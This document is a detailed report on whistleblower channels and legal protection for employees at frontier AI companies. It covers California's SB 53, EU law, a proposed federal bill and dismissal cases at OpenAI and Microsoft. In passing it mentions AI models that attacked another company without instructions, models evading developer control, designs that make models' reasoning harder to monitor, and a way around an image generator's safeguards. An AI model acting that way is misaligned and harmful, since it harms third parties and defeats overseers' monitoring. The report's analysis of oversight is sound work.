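AIWI has designed an anonymous survey for employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft AI and xAI. The questions cover what concerns people could raise, what stops them and which channels they know about. An ethics board at Coventry University approved the questions. To exclude impostors, AIWI included questions about the industry that only insiders should be able to answer. AIWI promised a report but doesn't seem to have published any results as of December 2026.

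AIWI reports from earlier interviews that many current and former insiders at frontier AI companies didn't know about their company's reporting system or didn't understand it. One respondent to an earlier anonymous survey found it uncomfortable even to ask about the procedure. Another expected that using official channels would lead to "subtle, indirect consequences" rather than dismissal. A former insider claimed that managers automatically learned who had attended whistleblowing training.

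AIWI doesn't say how many people it interviewed, and people with bad experiences may be more eager to talk to it, so the accounts can't show how common such fears are. Companies could still address these fears cheaply by training all employees on the reporting system, so that attending doesn't reveal an intention to report, and by asking them each year whether they trust it.

### What the figures from securities cases show

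AIWI often cites two figures from cases involving the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets and pays rewards for useful tips. In 2021, about 75% of award recipients had first raised the problem inside their company. According to AIWI, 95% of the retaliation cases that the SEC documented involved people who had reported internally first.

The 75% figure covers only people who reported to the SEC and won an award. It leaves out employees who gave up after nobody listened, and those who had no reason to contact the SEC because their company fixed the problem. It is therefore good evidence that successful whistleblowers often try their employer first, but not of how often internal reports work.

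The 95% figure is the share of punished employees who had reported internally first, which is different from the chance of being punished for doing so. Suppose 1,000 employees report wrongdoing, 950 internally first and 50 to an authority first, and employers punish a tenth of each group. Of the 100 people punished, 95 reported internally first, even though both groups faced the same risk. If only 750 of the 1,000 had reported internally first, the same 95% would mean that their risk was about six times that of people who went to an authority first. To compare the risks, a researcher would need to know how many people in each group reported and were not punished. The 75% figure doesn't provide this because it covers only award winners.

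Internal reporters could plausibly still face a higher risk, since an employer can't punish someone it doesn't know about. AIWI elsewhere attributes a figure of over 90% to research by the whistleblower lawyer Stephen Kohn and colleagues, but this covers retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws more generally. Kohn leads the National Whistleblower Center, which advises insiders to generally avoid internal channels, especially if reports go to company lawyers, whose duty is to the company rather than the employee.

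That advice seems too strong for most safety problems at a frontier AI company. Financial fraud is illegal and has a regulator that pays for tips, whereas a careless test of a model may break no law. Colleagues are also more likely than a regulator to understand the problem in time to fix it. AIWI itself cites a study of nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 listed American companies, in which companies with more reports had fewer and smaller government fines and lawsuits. Well-run companies may encourage more reports, so the study doesn't prove that the reports prevented fines or lawsuits, but it suggests that a high number of reports isn't a bad sign.

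People also tend to use both routes. AIWI looked at six technology cases with publicly named whistleblowers and found that each person tried internal channels before going outside, and that the company changed something every time. These are famous cases, so they probably overstate how often speaking up succeeds. AIWI advises consulting an independent lawyer before escalating a serious concern, which is sensible even for someone who intends to keep the concern inside the company.

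### The engineer's report, day by day

Suppose the engineer in the invented case works under OpenAI's policy. It is Monday, the launch is a week away, and her manager won't delay it to close the monitoring gap.

| When | What happens |
|---|---|
| Monday | She reports the gap to Compliance as a safety concern and as possible misconduct |
| By Wednesday | OpenAI aims to acknowledge the misconduct report, but has no deadline for answering the safety concern |
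| Thursday and Friday | Compliance may consult experts and refer the concern to the Safety Advisory Group |
| Next Monday | The launch goes ahead unless someone with authority postpones it |
| Day 30 | OpenAI should have sent an update on the misconduct report, more than three weeks after the launch |
| 30 to 45 days after an investigation closes | Compliance may ask whether she has suffered retaliation, though it promises this only for certain kinds of case |

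The safety track is more likely to help her before the launch because it addresses her main question, which is whether the people approving the release know that the tests ran without monitoring. She should put the launch date at the top of her report and ask Compliance to inform the Safety Advisory Group before then. If she hears nothing by Thursday, she can contact a member of the group herself, since OpenAI encourages people to discuss safety through ordinary channels.

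The misconduct track depends on whether her manager broke a rule on purpose. OpenAI's rules now require the missing monitoring, so his remark about the schedule may be evidence that he did. But he may have believed the rule didn't apply to these tests. She should report his words accurately and leave the conclusion to the investigator.

Reporting anonymously wouldn't hide her identity from the manager, who already knows she objected. Giving her name would let Compliance call her the same day, which matters with a week left. She should store her notes on the company's systems and not message an outside evaluator about the gap, even if that might seem helpful.

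If Compliance replies that the executives know about the gap and have accepted the risk, OpenAI's policy gives her no appeal. She could still ask them to record their reasons, or contact the California attorney general without telling the company.

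## What the law protects when an AI worker speaks up

The engineer in the invented case can contact the California attorney general without telling her company. If the company finds out and fires her, her chances in court depend heavily on whether she reported a violation of the law. Most legal protection for American private-sector workers covers reports of lawbreaking, and many dangers from AI break no law. For example, no American statute forbids a company from training a model it can't reliably control.

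Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) point out in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that the federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers warnings about a "substantial and specific" danger to the public, but only from government employees. Federal whistleblower laws for private companies mostly cover specific kinds of wrongdoing, such as securities fraud. California and the European Union now give AI workers some protection, but an American who takes a safety concern to a journalist still has almost none.

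### OpenAI's exit agreements and the "Right to Warn"

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher at OpenAI, resigned in April 2024 because he no longer trusted the company to act responsibly as its models improved. OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement, and those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused to sign, though he stood to lose nearly $2 million.

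The news site Vox described the agreements in May. Sam Altman said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. The company dropped the condition and released most former employees from their promise. Publicity solved the problem when the law offered what Sayidali and colleagues call "scant protection".

On 4 June 2024, Kokotajlo and twelve other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Six of them signed anonymously. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help them because many of the risks they feared weren't yet illegal, and they asked AI companies for four things:

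1. Companies should not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or take away earned pay because of such criticism.
2. They should offer a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
3. They should let current and former employees raise concerns with the public too, as long as those employees protect trade secrets.
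4. They should not retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

The request about confidential information is the most contentious, because it would let an employee decide for herself that the other routes had failed. The signatories did accept that people should use an anonymous process first, once an adequate one existed. OpenAI now has an anonymous hotline but still treats leaks to the media as misconduct.

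### California's two laws

California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, protects any employee who has reasonable cause to believe that her employer has broken a law and reports it to a government agency, a manager, or a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem. In January 2026 the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, added protection for some employees who report a danger even if no law has been broken.

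SB 53 also makes the general whistleblower law more useful by requiring large frontier AI companies to follow their published safety frameworks and barring them from making materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Any employee can therefore report a breach of either duty as a violation of state law, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. An evaluator who saw her company skip a test that its framework promised now has a fairly good legal case, which would have been weak in 2025.

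The rules on dangers protect fewer people. They bind every company that has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including companies with less than $500 million in revenue. In January 2026 the Institute could publicly identify only OpenAI and xAI as above that line, though the list is probably longer now. But the rules protect only a "covered employee", which Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* defines as someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A court might include only the safety team, or it might include everyone who works on information security, because damage from stolen model parameters can count as such an incident.

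A covered employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger because of a "catastrophic risk". This means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve at least one of the following:

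- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- a cyberattack, or an act such as murder, extortion or theft, that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight
- a model evading the control of its developer or user.

An employee who had foreseen the Hugging Face breach might not have met this test. The models attacked another company without instructions, which fits the definition, but the damage was presumably far below $1 billion. She would have needed to argue that the same weakness could lead to something much worse. A cyberattack directed by a person doesn't fit the second item, however large it is.

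Under the text of SB 53 that FindLaw publishes, a covered employee may report to the attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over her, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. The Institute warns that "federal authority" may not include members of Congress. The law doesn't expressly protect disclosure to the public, even when the danger is imminent.

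Large companies must also give covered employees an anonymous internal reporting channel. They must update the person who made the report every month, and share reports and responses every quarter with their officers and directors, except any the report accuses. A covered employee can use the channel if she believes in good faith that there is a danger or a violation. To win a retaliation case, she needs reasonable cause for that belief, which is harder to show. She could therefore use the channel properly and still have no claim if the company identified and punished her.

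A worker who sues over retaliation needs to show only that her report probably contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same for legitimate, independent reasons. A court can order temporary relief while the case continues, and must consider whether the punishment might deter her colleagues from speaking up. If she wins, the court can make the company pay her lawyers' fees.

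The fine is at most $10,000 per violation, which wouldn't deter a frontier AI company, so damages and bad publicity matter more. A worker who wants the state's help generally has to file a complaint with California's Labor Commissioner within a year, according to the California Department of Industrial Relations' *Laws that Prohibit Retaliation and Discrimination*.

### European Union law

The EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 has applied to breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026. Member states implement the Directive through their own laws, so penalties and procedures vary. The Directive protects many more people than SB 53 does, including contractors, volunteers, job applicants, former employees and the staff of suppliers. It also protects colleagues and relatives who might suffer because of a report.

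A person needs reasonable grounds to believe that her information is true and concerns a breach. She can report a breach that hasn't happened yet but very likely will. The Directive mainly covers lawbreaking, but this matters less in Europe than in the United States, because the AI Act requires companies to assess and reduce the serious risks of their most capable models. Ignoring a serious danger may therefore be a breach. However, the Act excludes some research and testing done before a model reaches the market, so it does not cover some dangers inside the laboratory.

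Employees can report inside the company or go straight to an authority. In November 2025 the EU's AI Office opened an online tool where people can make reports about AI models anonymously and answer follow-up questions. Ganz and Koch (2026), in *AI Whistleblowing Law*, call it the world's first whistleblowing channel that specialises in AI. Under the Directive, whoever receives a report should acknowledge it within seven days and normally give feedback within three months.

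The Directive also protects a worker who goes to the press, but only if she meets one of two conditions. The first is that she has already reported to an authority and nobody took appropriate action in time. The second is that she has reasonable grounds to believe that the breach is an imminent or manifest danger to the public, or that reporting to the authority would bring retaliation or have little chance of success. If her employer then punishes her, the employer has to prove that it had other good reasons.

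### New York and Illinois

New York protects employees, former employees and individual contractors who reasonably believe that an employer's activity is illegal or poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. They can tell a supervisor or a public body, including a legislator or regulator. Before going to a public body, they normally have to make a good-faith effort to tell the employer, but not if the danger is imminent or the employer might destroy evidence.

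Since January 2025, Illinois has protected employees who report similar dangers. Neither its law nor New York's mentions AI or requires the danger to be potentially catastrophic, so an employee in New York might be protected for reporting a danger that threatens only one person, which SB 53 wouldn't cover. Most other states protect only reports of lawbreaking.

### The proposed federal law

Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, and colleagues from both parties introduced a federal bill, the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, in May 2025. It would protect current and former employees and contractors who report a violation of federal law involving AI. It would also protect those who report security lapses that could let someone steal an advanced system, or a company's failure to "appropriately respond" when AI may pose a substantial and specific danger to national security or to people's health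 or safety.

The danger standard comes from the law on government employees. Sayidali and colleagues observe that courts haven't required a catastrophe before someone may speak up, but they consider how likely, imminent and serious the harm is. A general fear of superintelligence would probably not meet the standard, whereas a report that a particular model can get past particular controls might well meet it.

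The words "appropriately respond" have drawn the most criticism from the bill's supporters. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, argue that under this wording a whistleblower would have to show both a danger and an inadequate response, and a company could cite any cosmetic measure in its defence. They want Congress to delete the phrase. Deleting it would improve the bill, but the problem may be smaller than they suggest, because the bill protects reports of anything a person "reasonably believes" to be a violation. A whistleblower could be wrong about the company's response and still be protected.

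A worker who suffered retaliation would complain to the Department of Labor, and could go to federal court if the department hadn't decided within 180 days. If she won, she would get her job back, compensation, and double back pay. No contract could waive these rights or force her into private arbitration first.

Twenty-two groups backed the bill in a letter described in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, but the bill was still in committee in June 2026. That month Grassley and the Democratic senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as essential. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the defence bill on 8 December, and its announcement doesn't mention AI whistleblowers. Neither Grassley's bill nor the amendment was law at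 that point, so employees couldn't rely on either for protection. If the current Congress doesn't pass Grassley's bill before its term ends in January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it.

### The laws compared

| Law | Who has protection | What they can report | Whom they can tell | Main remedies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, general law | Employees | Violations of law | Government agencies; managers and colleagues who can act | Damages, court orders, a penalty of up to $10,000 |
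| California, SB 53 | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | Catastrophic risks; breaches of SB 53 | The attorney general; federal authorities; managers and covered colleagues who can act | Court orders, legal fees, a heavy burden of proof on the company |
| New York | Employees, former employees and individual contractors | Violations of law; substantial and specific dangers | Supervisors; public bodies, usually after telling the employer | Reinstatement, back pay, a penalty of up to $10,000, sometimes punitive damages |
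| Illinois | Employees | Violations of law; substantial and specific dangers | Supervisors and senior officers; government agencies | Reinstatement, back pay, damages |
| European Union | Almost anyone with a work-related connection to the company | Breaches of the AI Act, including likely future ones | The company; national authorities; the AI Office; the public under certain conditions | Set by each member state; the employer must justify any punishment |
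| Federal bill, not law by 8 December 2026 | Employees and contractors, current and former | Violations of federal law on AI; security lapses; failure to respond to substantial and specific dangers | Managers and colleagues who can act; regulators; law enforcement; Congress | Reinstatement, double back pay, compensation |

### Trade secrets and false alarms

Protecting trade secrets is a good reason to limit who may receive reports, but a poor reason to forbid reports to officials. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act already protects people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The Act doesn't clearly protect a warning about a danger that breaks no law.

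Even advocates of stronger protection disagree about whether it should cover going to the press. In July 2026 Gitau and colleagues recommended protecting public disclosure when other reports have failed or would be futile, or when the danger is imminent and serious. Koch and Ganz, two of the four people who wrote that recommendation, advise against such protection in their own guide, published the same month, because American law has no precedent for it. The European rule is a reasonable compromise because it normally gives an authority time to act before anyone publishes a secret, which cannot be undone.

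Companies may worry about false alarms, or about poor performers who file a report to avoid dismissal. The laws limit these risks by requiring a reasonable or good-faith belief, and SB 53 still lets companies discipline people for unrelated conduct. A mistaken report to an attorney general doesn't stop a launch by itself. Under strong protection, a manager with poor records may be unable to prove that she had a good reason to dismiss someone, but that drawback seems worth accepting when the possible harm is so large.

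According to figures Ganz and Koch cite, whistleblower protections uncover 40% of fraud in other industries, compared with 16.5% for internal audits. This suggests that insiders notice a great deal that auditors miss, but it doesn't show how many would have stayed silent without legal protection. A report also achieves little if the recipient can't judge it. The Institute for Law & AI says California's agencies need specialised expertise to assess AI risks, and that the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when a danger doesn't involve breaking the law.

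### Contractors and outside testers

Frontier AI companies often use contractors for safety testing, but SB 53 protects only employees. Amendments to the bill removed contractors, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The federal bill would cover contractors but probably not the staff of an outside evaluation organisation, who have no contract with the AI company themselves. One of them might discover that a company had reported only the favourable test results and have no legal protection for speaking up.

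Earlier whistleblower laws also covered too few workers. After the Enron scandal, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 to protect employees who reported fraud at listed companies. Gitau and colleagues report that officials dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases, many because the person worked for a private subsidiary. Congress later added subsidiaries, and in 2014 the Supreme Court held that the law also covers contractors' employees. AI workers could face years of similar disputes unless Congress defines the protected group more broadly from the start.

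Unpaid testers are in an even weaker position, because a company can close their accounts. Companies need to be able to remove someone who breaks their terms, and they might invite fewer testers if every closed account could lead to a lawsuit. Legislators could forbid a company to withdraw access because of a protected report, while letting it enforce its terms in other cases.

### Agreements and equity

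American courts generally enforce non-disparagement agreements like other contracts, with important exceptions. California limits these agreements for departing employees, who can still discuss conduct at work that they have reason to believe is unlawful. SB 53 forbids frontier developers from entering into contracts that prevent covered employees from making the reports it protects. Neither rule clearly lets a former employee publicly criticise a company over a danger that breaks no law, which is what Kokotajlo wanted to be free to do.

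An agreement can silence people even when no court would enforce it. Sayidali and colleagues cite a March 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, which found that people stay quiet because they don't know that a sweeping agreement is unenforceable. Even when a contract contains an exception for whistleblowers, an employee may not find or understand one sentence in a long document, and few people want to test it against a company's lawyers.

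Financial regulation handles this better. The SEC's Rule 21F-17 forbids companies from impeding contact with the regulator, so the SEC can punish a company for a silencing agreement even if nobody has tried to speak. One such case in fiscal year 2024 led to an $18 million penalty. The federal AI bill would make the rights it grants impossible to waive, but it contains no similar rule against asking employees to sign such agreements.

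Equity gives frontier AI companies unusual power over their staff. Ganz and Koch cite self-reported median pay of about $557,000 a year for engineers at Anthropic, with 44–57% of it in equity. Private companies often decide when employees can sell their equity and who may take part, so an engineer may need the company's help to sell equity worth roughly $245,000 to $317,000 a year.

Grassley's bill would double a whistleblower's back pay, but doesn't specify whether back pay includes equity. Ganz and Koch think people could probably recover lost equity under existing case law, but the article they wrote with Sayidali warns that a court might find a private company's shares too speculative to value. Congress could settle this by adding a sentence to the bill that says whether back pay includes equity. Foreign employees who lose their jobs can also lose the right to stay in the country while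 their case continues, which money doesn't solve.

### Would the engineer have protection?

The engineer works in California, but the table also shows how she would fare if the same company employed her elsewhere or if Congress passed the federal bill.

| Law | Her employer | A regulator | A safety organisation | A journalist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, general law | Probably, if the published framework requires monitoring | Probably, on the same condition | No | No |
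| California, SB 53's rule on dangers | Doubtful | Doubtful | No | No |
| New York or Illinois | Possibly, if she can show a substantial and specific danger | Possibly, on the same condition | No | No |
| European Union | Yes, if she reasonably suspects a breach of the AI Act | Yes, on the same condition | Not for a private disclosure | Only under the conditions for going public |
| Federal bill | Possibly | Possibly | No | No |

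She should first check whether the company's published framework promises to monitor tests like these. If it does, the gap is probably a breach of SB 53, and both her conversation with her manager and a call to the attorney general would count as protected reports. If the requirement appears only in an internal rule, breaking it isn't illegal in itself, and she would need to identify another violation, such as a false public statement that the company monitored every test. The general law also protects employees who refuse to take part in illegal acts, so the company couldn't lawfully punish her for declining to help write such a statement.

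Her protection for reporting the danger itself is much weaker. She may not be a covered employee, and a lack of monitoring doesn't show that a catastrophe is likely. Her case would be stronger if earlier tests had shown that the model could carry out serious cyberattacks on its own, because she could then explain what might happen during an unmonitored test.

In New York she would already have met the usual requirement to tell her employer, but would still have to show that the danger was specific. Under the federal bill, her manager's refusal to delay the launch would help her argue that the company hadn't responded appropriately.

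If she worked in the EU, she could contact the AI Office immediately. A complaint about the test alone might fall under the exclusion for research, so she should explain that the company is about to release a model without properly assessing its risks. Going straight to a journalist would be risky even there because, although the launch is a week away, she has no evidence of an imminent or manifest danger to the public.

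In California, a leak could also weaken her protection for earlier reports. Suppose she tells the attorney general about the gap on Tuesday and gives a journalist confidential test records on Wednesday. If the company fires her on Friday, it can argue that it fired her for the leak, and a court might accept that as a legitimate, independent reason. Sending the records to a safety organisation would create the same problem.

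She can still get outside advice before she reports anything. A lawyer can tell her whether the gap probably breaks a law. AIWI's Third Opinion service lets people question independent experts without revealing confidential information. She could ask how much an unmonitored test weakens a safety assessment, without naming the company or the model.

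## What happened to AI workers who spoke up

The engineer in the invented case would risk her job, with little legal protection, if she sent test records to an outside safety organisation. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for mishandling sensitive information, reportedly after investigating their chats with an outside safety researcher. They deny leaking anything and say they were dismissed for their work on safety. Neither side has published evidence that would settle the dispute. Other cases at OpenAI and Microsoft had different outcomes, and they can't show how often companies punish people who raise concerns.

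### The dismissals at OpenAI

Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni all worked on safety and alignment. Korbak was the technical contact for METR when it investigated the Hugging Face breach, and Balesni also worked on that investigation. Wang co-led OpenAI's work on safety cases. Before joining OpenAI, the three had started a paper on chain-of-thought monitorability, or how well people can follow what a model is doing by reading its written reasoning.

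OpenAI was under pressure over the same subject. On 9 September, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) released a letter in which he told Sam Altman he was troubled by reports that the company had restricted independent auditing, and that its new model Astra was even harder to audit. That month The Information published an article about model designs that make a model's reasoning less visible to people, and OpenAI suspected a leak.

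The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) summarises The Wall Street Journal's reporting on the investigation. At meetings in September, OpenAI's security staff asked the researchers to unlock their own phones and then show their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. The company suspected them of giving model design details to Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood Research, which had investigated the breach alongside METR. Some of the chats reportedly used disappearing messages, which Signal deletes after a set time. The company had other reasons to worry about its secrets, as police had arrested an OpenAI engineer a few weeks earlier who was accused of bugging an executive meeting room.

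OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, on 1 October. In its first statement, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026), the company said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". A week later the three published a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They also posted individual accounts, which NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports.

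| | Reason OpenAI gave, according to the researcher | The researcher's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and he tried to follow policies that OpenAI was still writing |
| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations | He kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing anything |
| Wang | Accessing an executive's email | She had been helping with recruiting, had asked IT to remove her access, and opened a sensitive message by accident |

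Korbak says OpenAI gave him no details and put nothing in writing. Wang says the executive's messages appeared in her inbox with nothing to distinguish them. She says she told the executive about her mistake within minutes.

OpenAI replied on 9 October that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). It told NPR that each of the three had broken its policies more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. It also released an internal memo in which an unnamed research leader wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns."

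### What the three asked for

The letter ends with three recommendations. OpenAI should keep Altman's promise to give independent evaluators employee-like access, and not use the dismissals as an excuse to drop it. It should not go ahead with designs that make frontier models harder to monitor while it relies on monitoring for safety. It should also publicly support open discussion between its researchers and outside experts, with clear rules on how employees may work with them.

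OpenAI said it agreed with all three recommendations. The researchers had feared that OpenAI would stop working with METR, but it included METR in the pilot it announced in November. METR's access was much narrower than Altman had promised, however. The second recommendation is harder to check from outside because it depends on designs that OpenAI keeps secret.

Twenty House Democrats, led by Greg Casar of Texas, took up the case on 29 October. Constantin reports that they sent Altman 11 sets of questions and asked him to promise not to fire people who share safety information. They asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why that justified dismissal, and whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups.

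OpenAI had until 13 November to answer. It doesn't seem to have published a reply, though it may have answered privately. According to the follow-up letter from Representative Casar's office, when he wrote about the breach in August, OpenAI pointed him to material it had already published, such as a conference talk and a blog post. A similar answer this time wouldn't help much, since OpenAI has published very little about the dismissals. The company can also decline to answer, because a letter from members of Congress isn't a subpoena.

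### What is still in dispute

Both sides accept that Korbak and Balesni dealt with outside safety organisations as part of their jobs, and that Wang opened an executive's email. They disagree about whether any of this broke a rule that was clear at the time, and whether OpenAI would have dismissed someone else for it.

The three say they weren't the source of The Information's article and had no reason to be, because it undermined their efforts to get companies to agree on limits for such designs. That is a fair point about motive, but OpenAI's public statements don't accuse them of giving the story to the press. Someone could pass a secret to a safety researcher in good faith and have nothing to do with a later article. The letter mentions a rumour about a shared board-level memo, which the researchers say OpenAI never raised with them, but not the phone checks or the Signal chats, which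 became widely known only later in October.

The disappearing messages prove little either way. Many people turn the setting on for all their chats, and it is a sensible precaution in case a phone is stolen. But OpenAI's policy counts using unapproved communication channels as misconduct, and a safety researcher discussing sensitive work would have been wise to avoid Signal for that reason alone. The setting may also have hurt the researchers, because they can't use deleted messages to show that their conversations were harmless.

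Three colleagues with the same cause lost their jobs on the same day for three different reasons, which looks suspicious. An innocent explanation is that a single leak inquiry examined all of them and found separate problems. That is only partly reassuring, because an investigator who reads enough of anyone's messages will probably find a broken rule, and the company can then choose whom to punish. The most useful evidence would therefore be how OpenAI treated employees who made similar mistakes but hadn't argued with it about safety. The House Democrats asked instead about other dismissed critics.

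OpenAI's secrecy has some justification. It can't describe a leaked design without leaking it again, and employers usually avoid publishing details about former staff. But it could still tell the researchers privately what they did wrong. Balesni invited the company to write to them and predicted that it wouldn't, because he thinks the stated reason is a pretext.

A court could order OpenAI to hand over its records. Under the California laws described above, telling METR or Greenblatt about a danger wouldn't count as a protected report, since neither is a public authority. Objections the three raised with their managers might count if they concerned a breach of the law or a catastrophic risk. Gantt, a Harvard law student, notes on the labour-law blog OnLabor that a dismissed worker might also sue for wrongful termination in violation of public policy, and that people may keep quiet simply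 because they are unsure what the law permits.

### Where consultation ends and disclosure begins

Frontier safety research depends on outsiders. METR couldn't have investigated the Hugging Face breach without someone at OpenAI explaining how the company's systems worked, which was Korbak's job. He could do it badly by saying too little as well as too much. If he held back a relevant detail, METR might reach the wrong conclusion about why the models behaved as they did.

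Balesni's work was even harder to keep within clear limits. He was trying to get several companies to commit to models that people can monitor. Negotiators need to know roughly which designs would break such a commitment, but a company's newest designs are among its most valuable secrets. He says he was coordinating with board members and senior executives and understood that they supported the work. But an executive can support a project without approving everything a researcher tells a competitor about it.

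OpenAI's written policy bans giving confidential information to third parties "without authorisation", which is hard to apply because authorisation can come from a signed form, a manager's informal approval or a team's usual practice. Korbak and colleagues say they relied on the working norms of the time, and that OpenAI was developing its policies for the investigation while it was under way. If that is right, OpenAI should have corrected them before dismissing them, unless they had plainly gone too far. If they ignored explicit instructions, as OpenAI's reference to "clear policies" suggests, dismissal is easier to defend.

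The dismissals could harm safety even if OpenAI had good grounds for them. Other employees know that three people who worked with outside experts have gone, but not what those people did wrong. Cautious employees may avoid such experts altogether. Wang believes this is already happening, though nobody seems to have measured it. OpenAI could reduce the problem without revealing secrets by publishing examples of what employees may discuss with an evaluator and what needs approval first.

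### Other cases at OpenAI and Microsoft

**Leopold Aschenbrenner** worked on OpenAI's superalignment team, which studied how to control AI much smarter than people. In 2023 he wrote a memo warning that the company's security was too weak to stop foreign spies from stealing its most important secrets. He later shared it with board members. OpenAI dismissed him in April 2024 over a different document, a set of ideas about safety that he had sent to three outside researchers for comment. He said he had checked it for sensitive material and that sharing such documents was normal at the company.

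Aschenbrenner also said OpenAI told him that the security memo was why it fired him instead of giving him a warning. The blog post *OpenAI 8 The Right to Warn* concludes that, if this is true, it sounds like retaliation against a whistleblower. OpenAI told The New York Times in July 2024 that his concerns had not led to his departure. His account shows how a company could punish an employee for a small breach but make the punishment severe because of an earlier complaint. He later founded an investment firm. OpenAI has since tightened its security a good deal, but it would have needed to anyway as its models became more valuable.

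**Anonymous OpenAI employees** filed a complaint with the SEC in 2024, alleging that the company's severance and nondisclosure agreements were illegally restrictive. Around the same time, The Washington Post reported that OpenAI had rushed safety tests of GPT-4 Omni to meet a May launch date, despite staff concerns. OpenAI denied cutting corners but admitted that the launch had been "stressful for our teams", according to the Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove its not silencing staff* (2024).

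The two disclosures soon prompted five senators to ask OpenAI how it was meeting its public promises on safety, according to Whistleblowers Blog's *Following Whistleblower Disclosure Senators Demand Answers from OpenAI*. Senator Chuck Grassley followed with a letter about the agreements. OpenAI published its first whistleblowing policy that October. It had already faced months of criticism over its exit agreements, so the complaint was probably only part of the reason for the policy. Because the employees stayed anonymous, the public can't tell whether any of them suffered for speaking up.

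**Shane Jones**, an engineering manager at Microsoft, tested the company's image generator, Copilot Designer, in his own time. In December 2023 he reported a way around its safeguards, and Microsoft told him to report it to OpenAI, which had made the underlying model. When he got no satisfactory answer, he posted an open letter on LinkedIn. He says Microsoft's lawyers told him to remove it, and he did. He then wrote to members of Congress, and in March 2024 to Microsoft's board and the Federal Trade Commission, which protects American consumers.

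Microsoft and OpenAI said that the technique Jones had reported did not bypass their safety systems. But Jones and the news channel CNBC showed that ordinary prompts could produce violent and sexualised pictures, and Microsoft blocked several of the prompts within days of CNBC's report. Jones still worked at Microsoft when he went public. His warning was unusually easy to check because any journalist could enter the same prompts and look at the results, which outsiders can't do with an unreleased model.

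**Ryan Beiermeister** led the product policy team at OpenAI, which wrote rules for how people may use the company's products. The Wall Street Journal reported in February 2026 that OpenAI had dismissed her in January after a male colleague accused her of sex discrimination. She called the accusation "absolutely false". Before her dismissal, she told colleagues she opposed a planned "adult mode", which would let ChatGPT produce erotic text. She worried about its effect on users and doubted that the company could keep it away from teenagers. OpenAI said her departure had nothing to do with any issue she had raised. In March it postponed adult mode, citing higher priorities.

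This case is even harder for outsiders to judge than the October dismissals, because the accusation concerns behaviour towards a colleague and companies normally keep such complaints private. The order of events is consistent with retaliation, but also with a genuine complaint against someone who happened to hold an unpopular view. Raising a safety concern shouldn't protect anyone from a fair investigation of an unrelated complaint.

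### Why these cases can't give a rate of retaliation

AIWI publishes case studies of whistleblowers in AI and other technology companies, recording each person's concern, the effect of the warning and the support the person received. ChandiniStensel, who works at AIWI, writes on the Effective Altruism Forum that in most cases people raised the concern internally first, and usually went outside only after that had failed. The six named whistleblowers that AIWI examined elsewhere followed the same pattern, as did Jones.

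This contradicts the common belief that whistleblowers go straight to the press. But the collection, like the SEC's figures on award winners, leaves out almost everyone whose internal report worked, so it doesn't show that internal reports usually fail.

The same problem prevents anyone from calculating how often companies retaliate. Suppose 200 people at an AI company raise safety concerns in a year. The company deals properly with 180 people's concerns and ignores those of another ten. It quietly denies promotion to six people and dismisses four, who then speak to the press. A newspaper reader would see four people who spoke up, all of whom lost their jobs. The true rate of retaliation would be 5%, or ten people in 200, and most of those ten would never appear in any collection.

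Known cases can also make retaliation look rarer than it is. Some people sign an agreement not to talk, and others never connect a poor performance review with something they said months earlier. A visa holder may decide a public fight is too dangerous. Companies hold most of the information researchers would need to work out the true rate, and even the companies may not notice subtler punishments.

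Individual cases are more useful for learning how disputes develop. Korbak, Balesni and Aschenbrenner all lost their jobs after sharing work with outsiders, and each says he was following the company's normal practice. An employee who wants to consult an outside expert can learn from these cases without knowing how common such dismissals are.

### Practical advice before speaking up

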